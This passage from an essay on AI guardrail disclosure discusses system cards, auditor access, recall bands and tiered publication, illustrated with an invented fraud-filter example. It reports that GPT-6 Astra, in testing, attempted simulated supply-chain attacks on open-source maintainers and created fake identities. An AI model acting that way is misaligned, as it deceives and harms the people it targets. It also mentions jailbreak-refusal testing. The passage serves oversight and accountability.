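Some critics object to how companies interpret the evidence they do publish. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that test results on ordinary tasks don't justify OpenAI's general claims about how well aligned Astra is, and that Anthropic has made the same mistake. It advises, "If you mean 'better on the evals,' say that." This is good advice for claims about guardrails too, because an auditor can check "refused 91.5% of these jailbreak prompts," while "significantly more robust"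 depends on what the company tested. OpenAI's system card does discuss many of the limits of its tests.

The announcement that most people read can also omit findings that are in the card. The security company Socket points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out unfavourable findings from outside evaluators. According to Socket, the card reports that Astra attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain open-source software and created fake identities. OpenAI had published the findings, but someone who read only the announcement would have had too favourable an impression. A short summary should include the most serious known gap as well as the best improvement.

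### Publishing some of it

A company could give auditors the complete residual-risk statement in confidence. The auditors would then publish how many fields the company withheld, why it withheld them, and whether they think the public version is fair. OpenAI doesn't publish its detailed biological-attack scenarios, but it has similarly shown them to selected outsiders for feedback.

Confidential access is useful only if the auditors have enough time and independence. The AI Security Institute had limited time to test Astra and couldn't complete some of its planned work. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays may hesitate to publish a damaging opinion. For catastrophic hazards, a public body should also be able to see the full statement, because the company shouldn't decide alone whether to accept the risk.

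A company could also publish a range instead of an exact recall figure. Suppose the invented company reports fraud recall in ten-point bands. If recall falls from 79% to 71%, it stays in the 70% to 80% band, but the number of missed messages rises from 1,050 to 1,450 a month. Deployers would need a separate warning about the change. The band could also make the test look more precise than it is, because the interval around the measured 71% extends below the band, to about 66%.

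It would be better for the company to state a minimum, such as that its guardrail catches at least 65% of ordinary English fraud requests, which is just below the lower end of the interval. This gives a fraudster little help and doesn't overstate what the test showed. It also gives the company a reason to run a larger test, since a narrower interval would probably let it claim a higher minimum.

Delayed publication suits weaknesses that a developer can fix. When Astra found previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, OpenAI reported them privately and withheld details that could help attackers while systems remained unpatched. A guardrail developer could warn deployers about a new jailbreak immediately and publish a description after fixing it. The developer should also set a publication deadline, because some weaknesses, such as poor recall on fake invoices, may take years to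 improve.

Whatever a company withholds, it should write "withheld" in that field. Otherwise readers may confuse a secret result with a test that nobody ran. The invented company could divide its fraud entry like this:

| Part of the entry (invented data) | Public | Deployers, under contract | Auditors, in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Tested in English; other languages untested | Same | Same, with the test plan |
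| Recall | At least 65% on ordinary English requests | 213 of 300, with the interval and threshold | Results for every test case |
| Weak spots | Some kinds of business fraud pass more often | Fake invoices and bank notices: 39 of 90 caught | The missed messages |
| Remaining harm | $1,300 to $76,000 a month, mostly guesswork | Same, with the main assumptions | Full calculation |
| Acceptance | Head of consumer safety; date and expiry conditions | Same | Reasons for the decision and any objections |

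The company should publish less about biological weapons and keep the test messages private. It could still tell the public that the guardrail caught all 60 ordinary test cases, that nobody has tested its resistance to evasion, and who decided to release the product anyway. It should disclose the missing evasion test because an attacker gains little from knowing about it, while anyone asked to trust the product would want to know.
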